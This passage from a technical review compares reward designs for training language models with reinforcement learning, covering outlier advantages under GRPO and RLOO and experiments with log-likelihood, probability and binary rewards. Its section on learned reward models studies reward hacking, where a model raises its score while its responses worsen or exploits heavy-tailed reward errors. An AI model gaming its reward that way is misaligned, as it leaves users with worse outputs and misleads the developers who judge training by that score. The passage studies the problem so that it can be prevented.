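$$\frac{R-R/G}{R\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1},$$

and every other sample gets $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. The reward $R$ cancels. In a group of eight, the extreme sample gets 2.65 and the others about −0.38, whether $R$ is 1 or a million. If $R$ is negative, as it usually is for an extreme log-likelihood, the signs flip: the bad sample gets −2.65 and the others +0.38.

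By Samuelson's inequality, no value in a set of $G$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. GRPO therefore bounds the advantage even when the reward has no bound. The limit is 3.87 for a group of 16 and 5.57 for a group of 32.

RLOO has no such limit. The extreme sample's advantage is $R$, and each of the others has an advantage of $-R/(G-1)$. In a group of eight, a reward of −100 gives the extreme sample an advantage of −100 and each of the others +14.3. A reward of −1,000 makes these advantages ten times as large.

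GRPO's protection has a drawback when the other samples differ from one another. Suppose seven samples have log-likelihoods of −40, −41 and so on down to −46, and an eighth has either −43 or −143.

| Sample | GRPO, eighth at −43 | GRPO, eighth at −143 | RLOO, eighth at −43 | RLOO, eighth at −143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | +1.60 | +0.47 | +3.43 | +17.71 |
| −43 | 0 | +0.38 | 0 | +14.29 |
| −46 | −1.60 | +0.29 | −3.43 | +10.86 |
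| the eighth | 0 | −2.64 | 0 | −100 |

With the outlier, GRPO reinforces all seven ordinary samples almost equally, including the one at −46 that it would otherwise have discouraged. The gap between the best and the worst of the seven shrinks from 3.21 to 0.18. In general, if two ordinary samples differ by $d$ and the outlier lies a large distance $D$ below the rest, their GRPO advantages differ by about

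$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{G-1}}\cdot\frac{d}{D}.$$

The worse the outlier, the less the model learns about the other samples. RLOO keeps the gap at 6.86 in both cases, but the outlier adds about 14 to the advantage of every ordinary sample.

A push that all samples share cancels out when averaged over many groups, but in a single group it reinforces whatever the model happened to write. Geodesic, an alignment research group, simulated this kind of luck in a toy model with three possible actions, two of them equally good. Twenty RLOO runs started with equal probabilities for the two good actions but ended with very different ones, depending on which action was sampled early. The spread was wider with small batches and a high learning rate. Scaling up all rewards has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a group with enormous RLOO advantages resembles one trained at far too high a rate. The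 toy model is only an illustration, and Geodesic warn that language models may not behave this way.

With VR-CLI's raw reward option, a plan that multiplies the chapter's perplexity by ten scores −900. If the other 15 plans in a group of 16 score within a few percentage points of zero, two of them that differ by two points would differ by about 0.009 in GRPO advantage. The optional floor at zero prevents this. Such a plan is unlikely, though, because it would have to lower the log-likelihood of an average chapter by about 5,600 nats. Extreme scores are more likely with short answers, where a single badly predicted token can make up most of the score.

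### One extreme prompt in a batch

An outlier can also reduce the influence of the other prompts in a batch. GRPO prevents this because the squared advantages sum to $G$ in every group with unequal rewards, so prompts with more varied rewards get no extra weight. But RLOO advantages grow with the spread of the rewards. In the example above, the root-mean-square RLOO advantage is about 18 times as large in the group with the outlier as in the group without it.

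GRPO thus limits the outlier's effect on other prompts but loses most of the ranking within the outlier's own group. With RLOO, that ranking is kept, but the group can outweigh the rest of the batch. Clipping the norm of the whole gradient, a common safeguard, limits the step but shrinks every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so the outlier's share of the update doesn't change.

Even without outliers, long reference texts influence the update from an RLOO batch more than short ones unless the trainer divides the log-likelihood by the length of the text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found little difference between training with and without this division, but they trained on one dataset at a time, so short answers and long proofs never appeared in the same batch.

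### Errors in a learned reward

The problems described so far arise even if every reward is correct. A stronger reason for bounds is that extreme rewards may be wrong. Most of the evidence for this comes from learned reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score any response.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, PAR, subtracts the score of a response from the initial model and passes the difference through a sigmoid, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$:

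$$R_{\text{PAR}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, an algorithm in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict future rewards. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the responses got worse, a problem called reward hacking. After one pass through the data, another language model compared the trained model's responses with those of the initial model.

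| What PPO used as the reward | Win rate against the initial model, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score standardised with its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

A fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced reward hacking in a separate test. But clipping around the running mean failed completely, probably because the limits rose with the scores, so the model could keep inflating its scores. The logarithm of a sigmoid, like a log-likelihood, has an upper limit of zero and no lower limit. It did much worse than PAR, but the two methods also used different reference scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm.

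Fu and colleagues give two explanations for PAR's success. First, the reward model's preference for a response tracked the judged win rate only up to a preference of about 0.8, so very high scores carried little information. Second, large rewards made the critic's task harder. The critic predicts the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by $\gamma$. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but with their setting of $\gamma=0.999$ that limit is one million, so the theorem explains very little. The steadier critic loss they measured is better evidence.

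PAR's benefit was much less clear under GRPO, which, like RLOO, doesn't use a critic. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the raw reward's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while PAR's ended near 0.62. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly makes a good checkpoint easier to select before training goes wrong.

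In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is an error. They prove that a KL penalty can fail to stop training from increasing $X$ instead of $V$ if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

To see how, suppose the initial model produces rewards above $t$ with probability $q(t)$, and move that probability up to $c/t$. This raises the average reward by about $c$ or more, and the KL cost is roughly

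$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

Let $c=10$. With a heavy tail such as $q(t)=t^{-3}$, the KL divergence falls from 0.16 nats at $t=1{,}000$ to 0.0003 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. With a light tail such as $q(t)=e^{-t}$, it stays near 10 nats. So under a heavy tail, a model can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by producing a few responses with enormous errors, while being no better than before. Such models provably exist, but the proof doesn't establish whether training would find them. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Bounding each reward rules the problem out, but bounding only the average doesn't help.

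In both papers the danger comes from very high rewards, but the log-likelihood of a reference text can't rise above zero. It is unbounded only below, where the model has nothing to gain, so the construction by Kwa and colleagues is impossible for a log-likelihood reward. The model also can't choose which text is scored, whereas a learned reward model scores whatever the model writes.

The upper limit is a weak safeguard on long texts, though. The 300-token proof from earlier could gain nearly 390 nats before reaching it, and some of that gain might come from reasoning that mimics the style of the reference text or lists phrases likely to occur in it. A top threshold like VR-CLI's limits this because it adds no more reward once a plan reaches 2 percent, but that also means better plans earn nothing extra.

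### Accuracy and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a different reason for a bound. Their method, RLCR, trains a model to write an answer and then state its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. With $a=1$ for a correct answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R_{\text{RLCR}}=a-(q-a)^2.$$

The squared term, called the Brier score, lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating $p$ as its confidence.

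Now replace the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, which adds $\log q$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still optimal, but the expected reward becomes

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
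| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model whose best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Making correct answers worth 5 points instead of 1 lowers this cut-off to about 2 percent, but no finite number of points eliminates the problem.

RLCR, the bounded version, worked well in practice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 62.1 percent correctly when trained with RLCR and 63.0 percent when trained with a binary reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the binary reward. The main experiments by Damani and colleagues compare only these two rewards, so their case against the logarithm is theoretical. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier term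 and also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning.

That theory assumes that the model chooses an answer and then states its probability. With a reference text, the answer is fixed, so the model cannot choose an easy wrong one instead. In this setting the logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and its lack of a lower bound is useful. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, the probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 or zero. The log-likelihood penalises a probability of zero far more heavily and so discourages confident mistakes.

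### Rare tokens in the reference text

The evidence closest to this subject comes from supervised fine-tuning on reference texts. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared the usual objective, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, with the plain sum of their probabilities. Both belong to a family of losses,

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha=1$ gives the probability and $\alpha\to0$ gives the log-likelihood. The gradient on the correct token's logit, the number from which the model computes its probability, has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, that is 0.99 under log-likelihood and 0.0099 under the probability objective. For a token at 0.9, the values are 0.10 and 0.09. So the two objectives treat well-predicted tokens almost alike, and the main difference is how hard they push on rare ones.

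Which objective works better depends on how much the model already knows. The results below are average accuracy for maths and medicine, and exact-match scores for puzzles that require reading words drawn with text characters.

| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Log-likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
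| Text-art puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In maths, Li and colleagues also kept the log-likelihood but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. The score rose to 38.2, slightly better than with the probability objective, so the weakness of log-likelihood on this task seems to come from the low-probability tokens. They argue that when a strong model gives a token a very low probability, the token is often noise, whereas a weak model has to learn from such tokens because it predicts almost nothing well.

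If the scorer is the model in training, this result applies fairly directly to the prediction term of the gradient, which trains the model on the reference text. It is less clear how the result applies to the reasoning term. A rare token that no reasoning can predict has about the same log-likelihood in every sample of a group, so it cancels out of the advantages. The advantages then depend on the tokens whose probability changes with the reasoning. Some of these are tokens that good reasoning should predict, such as those in the key step of a proof, and others change by accident.

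Rare tokens may also cause more trouble in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. The log-likelihood has no lower limit, but its gradient with respect to a token's logit never exceeds 1, and the supervised update uses only that gradient. In the reasoning term, the log-likelihood itself multiplies the gradient, so an extreme value enters the RLOO update at full size.

### Noise from a single outcome

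A reward can also be extreme through luck. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, studied this in the game Twenty Questions, where a model asks questions to identify a hidden target. They rewarded each question by how much it narrowed down the possibilities. The realised reward uses the answer for the actual target. It is the logarithm of a ratio, much like a gain in log-likelihood:

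$$r=\log\frac{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{target, question})}{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{earlier answers, question})}.$$

The expected reward averages this quantity over all remaining targets and possible answers.

Suppose eight animals remain. A question that splits them four and four always earns $\log 2=0.69$ nats. A question that singles out one animal earns 2.08 nats if that animal is the target and 0.13 otherwise, for an average of 0.38. In one game out of eight, the worse question therefore earns three times as much as the better one.

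In the experiment, both versions used GRPO with eight samples per game state. On animals, the model trained on expected rewards identified the target in 43.3 percent of games, compared with 34.0 percent for the model trained on realised rewards. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities, at 17.3 percent compared with 23.3. Kriz and colleagues say that less noise fits the overall pattern but may not be the only cause. They repeated the evaluation three times but not the training, so luck in training could account for part of the difference. The hidden targets in training also came from only half of the 200 animals used to compute the rewards, so the two rewards did not have exactly the same average.

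A single reference text poses a similar problem. The published proof is one of many possible good proofs, and reasoning that leads to a different one may score badly. Averaging the reward over all good proofs is impossible, but a dataset with several reference texts per prompt would allow a rough approximation. A bound limits how much one lucky or unlucky match can affect the update, but unlike averaging, it also changes the expected reward.

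### Clipping, squashing, ranking and averaging

Several compromises exist between the raw reward and a few fixed steps. The table applies some of them under GRPO to the group with log-likelihoods from −40 to −46 and an outlier at −143. The sigmoid row assumes that the score without reasoning is −43.

| Treatment | −40 | −43 | −46 | −143 | Gap between −40 and −46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.47 | +0.38 | +0.29 | −2.64 | 0.18 |
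| Divide by the length of the text | +0.47 | +0.38 | +0.29 | −2.64 | 0.18 |
| Clip the advantages to between −1 and 1 | +0.47 | +0.38 | +0.29 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| Count rewards below −50 as −50 | +1.30 | +0.29 | −0.71 | −2.06 | 2.02 |
| Sigmoid of the gain over no reasoning | +1.44 | +0.17 | −1.09 | −1.22 | 2.53 |
| Ranks | +1.53 | +0.22 | −1.09 | −1.53 | 2.62 |

JEPO clips the advantages after dividing them by their standard deviation. By then, an outlier would already have inflated the standard deviation and shrunk the differences among the other samples' advantages. Limiting the reward before computing the standard deviation preserves these differences.

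Each of the three treatments that work here has a weakness. A fixed floor of −50 suits this prompt, but it would make all rewards equal for a proof with log-likelihoods around −300. The floor therefore has to depend on the prompt, for example by lying a set distance below the score without reasoning. A sigmoid centred on that score adapts to the prompt, but it levels off after a few nats. Gains on a long text can reach tens of nats, so most samples would get rewards of nearly 0 or nearly 1 unless the trainer first divided the gain by a suitable scale. Ranks need no scale, but they treat a lead of a thousandth of a nat like a lead of ten nats.

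Squashing the reward can also hide a pattern that is visible in the raw reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-likelihood of the reference answer. They found no such correlation with the probability reward, which squeezes all low probabilities together near zero.

One can also limit the influence of single tokens, as Ranard does with his floor of −2. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) average the token probabilities, which gives rare tokens little weight. They consider this an advantage because a change in one token's probability may reflect only a synonym. But it is a disadvantage if the token is the one the reasoning was supposed to predict.

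In their ablation, replacing the average with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5 percent. This is strong evidence against using the likelihood without a logarithm, but it doesn't show how a log-likelihood reward would have done.

RLPR also subtracts the score obtained without reasoning and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Leaving out this step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. If the trainer compares samples within a group, the subtraction alone can't change the advantages, so the benefit must have come from the clipping or from chance differences between runs. Like VR-CLI's floor, the clipping gives every sample in a group a reward of 0 when they all do worse than no reasoning, so the trainer can't tell which were better.

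Finally, RLPR drops prompts whose rewards vary too little, using a cut-off that follows the recent average of the groups' reward standard deviations. This works because the rewards are bounded. With raw log-likelihoods, a few groups with outliers could raise the average so much that the filter dropped ordinary, useful prompts and kept mainly those groups.

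## Controlled comparisons on questions with short answers

When the reference answer is only a few tokens long, a program can check a model's answers regardless of the reward used in training. Researchers can therefore train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how many questions each copy gets right.

### Binary, probability and log-likelihood rewards on maths problems

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on two sets of maths problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). Every run in the table below used RLOO with 32 samples per problem and the same learning rate. They trained with each reward on two random seeds and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

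They also tested two ways of producing the answer after the reasoning. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling at temperature 1 draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Model and dataset | Measure | Binary | Probability | Average token probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy success (%) | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
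| | Sampled success (%) | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 |
| | Perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy success (%) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| | Sampled success (%) | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| | Perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy success (%) | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| | Sampled success (%) | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 |
| | Perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
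| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy success (%) | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| | Sampled success (%) | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| | Perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Under greedy decoding, the choice of reward makes little difference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood-based reward beats the binary one with 32 samples, but in their figures log-likelihood is slightly behind for Qwen on DeepScaleR, with or without division by length. Most of the other leads are between half a point and two points, too small to establish with two runs per reward. The clearest lead is for Llama on DeepScaleR, where log-likelihood beats binary by about 4 points. The probability reward gains about 3 points there, so most of that lead doesn't depend on the logarithm.

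When the model samples its answers, the log-likelihood reward trails the binary reward by about 7 points for Llama on MATH and by 10 to 13 points in the other three cases.

Perplexity shows the opposite ranking. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, binary training even worsened perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, while greedy success rose from 14.0 to 38.3 percent. These perplexities come from one piece of reasoning per question, which understates how well a reasoning model predicts the answer. But log-likelihood training still leads when the answer's probability is averaged over 32 pieces of reasoning. For Llama on MATH, the log-probability is then −0.68 nats per token, against −1.32 with the probability reward.

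Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning also reached a low perplexity on that task (2.6), but its success rate with greedy decoding was 14.4 percent, below the untrained model's 17.1 percent. So on these questions, training with a log-likelihood reward does much more than train the model to predict reference answers directly.

The comparison's one flaw is that the runs differed in the scale of the reward as well as its shape. The "binary" reward was 100 for a correct answer, while a probability can't exceed 1. RLOO keeps the scale of the rewards, so the same KL penalty was much weaker relative to the binary reward. The penalty was small in every run, so this probably matters little.

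### Why sampling changes the ranking

Suppose a model's reasoning leaves three one-token answers plausible. In cases like this, the first answer is right 60 percent of the time, the second 30 percent and the third 10 percent. The expected log-likelihood is highest if the model gives the answers those probabilities. The expected probability reward and the expected binary reward are both highest if the model puts all the probability on the first answer. Training won't push the other probabilities to zero, so the second row gives each of them 0.001.

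| Reward | Probabilities of the three answers | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Probability or binary | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 60% | 60% | 15.9 |

Both models contain equal information about the answer and score the same under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the first model outputs its second or third answer 40 percent of the time. The second model almost never does, but its perplexity is very high because it assigns the right answer a probability of 0.001 in 40 percent of cases.

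The measured results follow this pattern closely. With the binary reward, Qwen's success rates on MATH under greedy decoding and sampling differ by only half a point, so its answers must be nearly deterministic once it has finished reasoning. With the log-likelihood reward, the gap is almost 13 points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain the gap the same way.

Someone who needs a single answer can easily avoid this drawback by decoding greedily, but it's harder to avoid in an application that samples at temperature 1.

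The average token probability fits the example less well. It lies between 0 and 1, yet it gave 3 to 8 points less sampled success than the probability reward, so a bounded reward doesn't guarantee sharp answers. The two rewards are identical for one-token answers, so the difference must come from answers with several tokens.

### Smaller groups and the earlier result against log-likelihood

Tang and colleagues found plain log-likelihood weaker than JEPO. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe this was because the earlier evaluation sampled answers at temperature 1. They also trained with JEPO, using groups of four as Tang and colleagues did, so their runs can be used to check this explanation.

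| Model and dataset | Decoding | Binary (%) | Log-likelihood (%) | JEPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy | 42.1 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| | Sampled | 40.3 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy | 53.2 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| | Sampled | 50.3 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 26.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| | Sampled | 21.1 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 37.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| | Sampled | 31.6 | 22.3 | 27.1 |

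JEPO beats plain log-likelihood by 3.5 to 6.2 points when the model samples its answers. Under greedy decoding, the difference ranges from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.6. Anyone who looked only at sampled answers would conclude, as Tang and colleagues did, that plain log-likelihood is clearly worse. The reason may be that JEPO takes the logarithm of the group's average probability, so a confident mistake is penalized little if another sample in the group is right, and training pushes the model less toward hedging after every piece of reasoning.

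Sampling is a better explanation than the prediction term, which Zhou and colleagues blamed. Tang and colleagues had given that term little or no weight on short answers, while the log-likelihood objective of Kwiatkowski and colleagues gives it full weight and still matched the binary reward under greedy decoding. The prediction term could still do harm that doesn't show up in greedy accuracy.

The smaller groups also removed log-likelihood's lead over the binary reward. Under greedy decoding, log-likelihood was ahead in three of the four cases with 32 samples but in only one with four samples. Log-likelihood has no lower bound, so a single very low value distorts the average of a small group, which may explain part of this change. It can't explain all of it, because the probability reward, which has no extreme values, also lost more than the binary reward in three of the four cases.

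### A second comparison, with GRPO

*GeneralThinker* compares a binary reward with raw log-likelihood under quite different conditions. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, trained with GRPO on 21,204 questions covering general subjects as well as maths, with eight samples per question. The update treated the reward as a constant, so it had no prediction term. All answers came from greedy decoding.

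| Benchmarks | Before training | Binary | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood with token corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven in maths and science (%) | 28.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| Average of four in general subjects (%) | 31.2 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

The two plain rewards perform equally well on maths and science, which agrees with the greedy results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. This also suggests that the log-likelihood reward's performance doesn't depend on a particular optimiser or on the prediction term, since GRPO limits how extreme an advantage can be.

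Log-likelihood scored higher than the binary reward on all four general benchmarks, but its 1.8-point lead is weak evidence because two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Redux, share questions, and scores seem to vary widely between runs. The method in the last column has a setting for the strength of its corrections, and strength 0 is plain log-likelihood. At strengths of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the general average was 36.4, 34.5, 37.0 and 35.0. These differences look more like chance than an effect of the setting, and they are as large as log-likelihood's lead.

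The corrections provide a small test of bounds. For each token of the reasoning, the method compares the token's probability when the prompt already contains the answer with its probability under the initial model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better than average get a larger advantage. Without limits, these corrections lowered the general average to 34.3 percent, and the KL divergence from the initial model fluctuated widely. The full method clips each correction at two standard deviations and prevents it from reversing the sign of the advantage. With these limits, the KL curve was much steadier, although clipping affected fewer than 5 percent of the tokens. The limits helped with a noisy adjustment to single tokens, while the reward for the whole sample remained a raw log-likelihood.

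### Probability rewards against verifiers

VeriFree and RLPR compare bounded likelihood rewards with rewards from a checker. The results show how well bounded rewards perform, but give no direct evidence about log-likelihood rewards.

Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree's probability reward to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens. The baseline used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether the answer was equivalent to the reference, with small penalties for wrong formatting and unsuitable length. Both benchmarks in the table are multiple-choice, and the models answered them with greedy decoding.

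| Model size | MMLU-Pro, verifier (%) | MMLU-Pro, probability (%) | SuperGPQA, verifier (%) | SuperGPQA, probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 63.0 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 65.9 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The probability reward is ahead in five of the six comparisons, by at most 1.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter model also reached a given accuracy in fewer steps with this reward, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the reward's lower noise.

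Another experiment tested whether a single reference answer is enough. The smallest model was trained on a set of maths problems with and without alternative correct ways of writing each answer. The alternatives helped only slightly, so variation in how a correct short answer is written seems to be a minor problem, but a proof can differ from its reference in far more ways.

In the training log of the 8-billion-parameter run, the average probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.82. Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate, so this doesn't prove that the reward can replace a test. Still, a probability averaged over short answers is easy to interpret, and no single sample can move the average far.

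Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 non-mathematics questions, without a limit on answer length. The figures below are averages over seven benchmarks, with answers sampled at temperature 1 for Qwen and 0.6 for the other two models.

| Model | Rule-based checker (%) | RLPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 52.6 | 53.6 |

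Some of RLPR's lead probably comes from the rule-based checker's mistakes. Yu and colleagues had people mark a sample of responses, then measured how well each reward separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule-based checker scored 0.95 on maths but only 0.61 on general questions, mainly because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

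On maths data, where the rules work well, adding the probability reward to them raised accuracy from 44.8 to 48.8 percent on TheoremQA but lowered it from 50.0 to 49.0 percent on Minerva, another set of quantitative problems.

With Qwen, RLPR also beat VeriFree, which averaged 49.4 percent in a reproduction by Yu and colleagues. This fits their ablation, where RLPR's average token probability did far better than the probability of the whole answer. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the two rewards about equally good on MATH and DeepScaleR under greedy decoding. Answer length probably explains the disagreement, because a product of token probabilities works for a number or a short formula but gets worse as the reference answer grows.

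### What MaxRL shows about the logarithm

MaxRL keeps the binary reward but maximises an approximation of the logarithm of the success rate, which gives hard prompts more weight.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests its method, MaxRL, on image classification, where the exact log-likelihood is easy to compute. A standard image network started from random parameters and had to choose among ImageNet's many classes, so almost all its early guesses were wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning made hardly any progress, even with many guesses per image. MaxRL used the same kind of right-or-wrong reward and, given enough guesses, closely followed training on the exact log-likelihood.

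The next tests used a 3-million-parameter model that finds routes through mazes and a 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table also includes PKPO, a method that directly maximises the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. All three methods drew 128 samples per prompt.

| Task | Measure | GRPO (%) | PKPO (%) | MaxRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
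| Mazes | Success in one attempt | 39.6 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| | At least one success in 256 | 43.0 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K | Success in one attempt | 29.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| | At least one success in 1,024 | 48.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL scored 4 points higher than GRPO with one attempt and almost 35 points higher with 1,024 attempts. It started more slowly and overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data, so a shorter experiment would have led to the opposite conclusion about single attempts.

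The paper also reports runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 maths problems with 16 samples each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the four main benchmarks. When the larger model answered by majority vote over thousands of attempts, MaxRL's gains over GRPO were mostly small, such as 74.0 against 72.4 percent on MATH-500. On the harder BeyondAIME, MaxRL scored 14 percent against GRPO's 7.

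Maximising the square root of the success rate $p$ favours hard prompts, but less strongly than maximising the logarithm, because the weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$ instead of $1/p$. MaxRL, which is based on the logarithm, did better than the square-root objective on mazes and GSM8K, and matched or beat it with the 4-billion-parameter model. The logarithm's stronger emphasis on hard prompts therefore seems useful, at least when a program marks the answers and hard prompts are not simply mislabelled.

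MaxRL can't show whether a log-likelihood is a good reward for comparing samples within a group, because it gives all correct attempts at a prompt one advantage and all incorrect attempts another. An incorrect attempt that nearly reached the answer gets the same advantage as nonsense. MaxRL also has no extreme rewards. Its experiments support using the logarithm to weight prompts against one another, which is only part of what a raw log-likelihood reward does.

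The paper extends MaxRL to rewards that aren't binary by maximising the logarithm of the average reward. The advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\bar R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average. This beat GRPO in a maze task that paid more for shorter routes. It requires rewards that are never negative, with an average above zero, so it could work with probabilities or with VR-CLI's piecewise rewards, but not with raw log-likelihoods.

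### How far the results apply to piecewise rewards

None of these experiments uses several thresholds to convert a likelihood into a reward. The "binary" reward of Kwiatkowski and colleagues has three levels, but the middle one rewards correct formatting, regardless of the likelihood of the reference answer.

A binary reward is still a useful proxy for studying one weakness of thresholds, which is that every sample in a group can earn the same reward. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, about 72 percent of groups of 32 contain no success, as do 96 percent of groups of four. Binary rewards nevertheless performed about as well as log-likelihood under greedy decoding, and their performance fell less when the groups were smaller. The information that thresholds discard can't have mattered much on MATH and DeepScaleR. But both models already solved 10 to 21 percent of the problems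 before training, so many groups probably contained both successes and failures. A dataset on which the model almost never succeeds would be a harder test.

The probability reward is a poorer proxy for VR-CLI's schedule, because it rises most steeply where the schedule levels off. Moving an answer's log-likelihood from −8 to −5 adds less than 0.01 to the probability, while moving it from −1 to 0 adds 0.63. VR-CLI gives half of its maximum reward for the first tiny improvement and only a tenth for reaching the last threshold. At the lower end, the schedule is more like a logarithm than a probability, so we can't infer from VeriFree's success how well such a schedule would work on short answers.

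The drop in sampled accuracy may not occur in VR-CLI at all. It happens because training changes the probabilities from which the model samples its answers. VR-CLI trains only the planner and keeps the scorer frozen, so a raw reward wouldn't make the story writer spread its probability over more continuations.

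## Experiments on stories, proofs and other long texts

Researchers have no program to mark a chapter or a written proof, so they measure success in other ways. Some ask readers which of two texts they prefer. Others measure how well the trained model predicts reference texts that it hasn't seen.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata collected 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so their models were unlikely to have already seen them. They trained on 22 books, used 4 to choose the best version of the model and kept 4 for testing. They left out the first two and last two chapters of each book, along with very short and very long chapters. That left 1,004 chapters for training and 181 for testing.

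The planner's prompt averages about 6,400 tokens, and the synopsis of the next chapter is typically 7 percent as long as the chapter. A useful plan therefore has to add detail to a known outline. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned to write the plans, and the frozen scorer also wrote new chapters from them.

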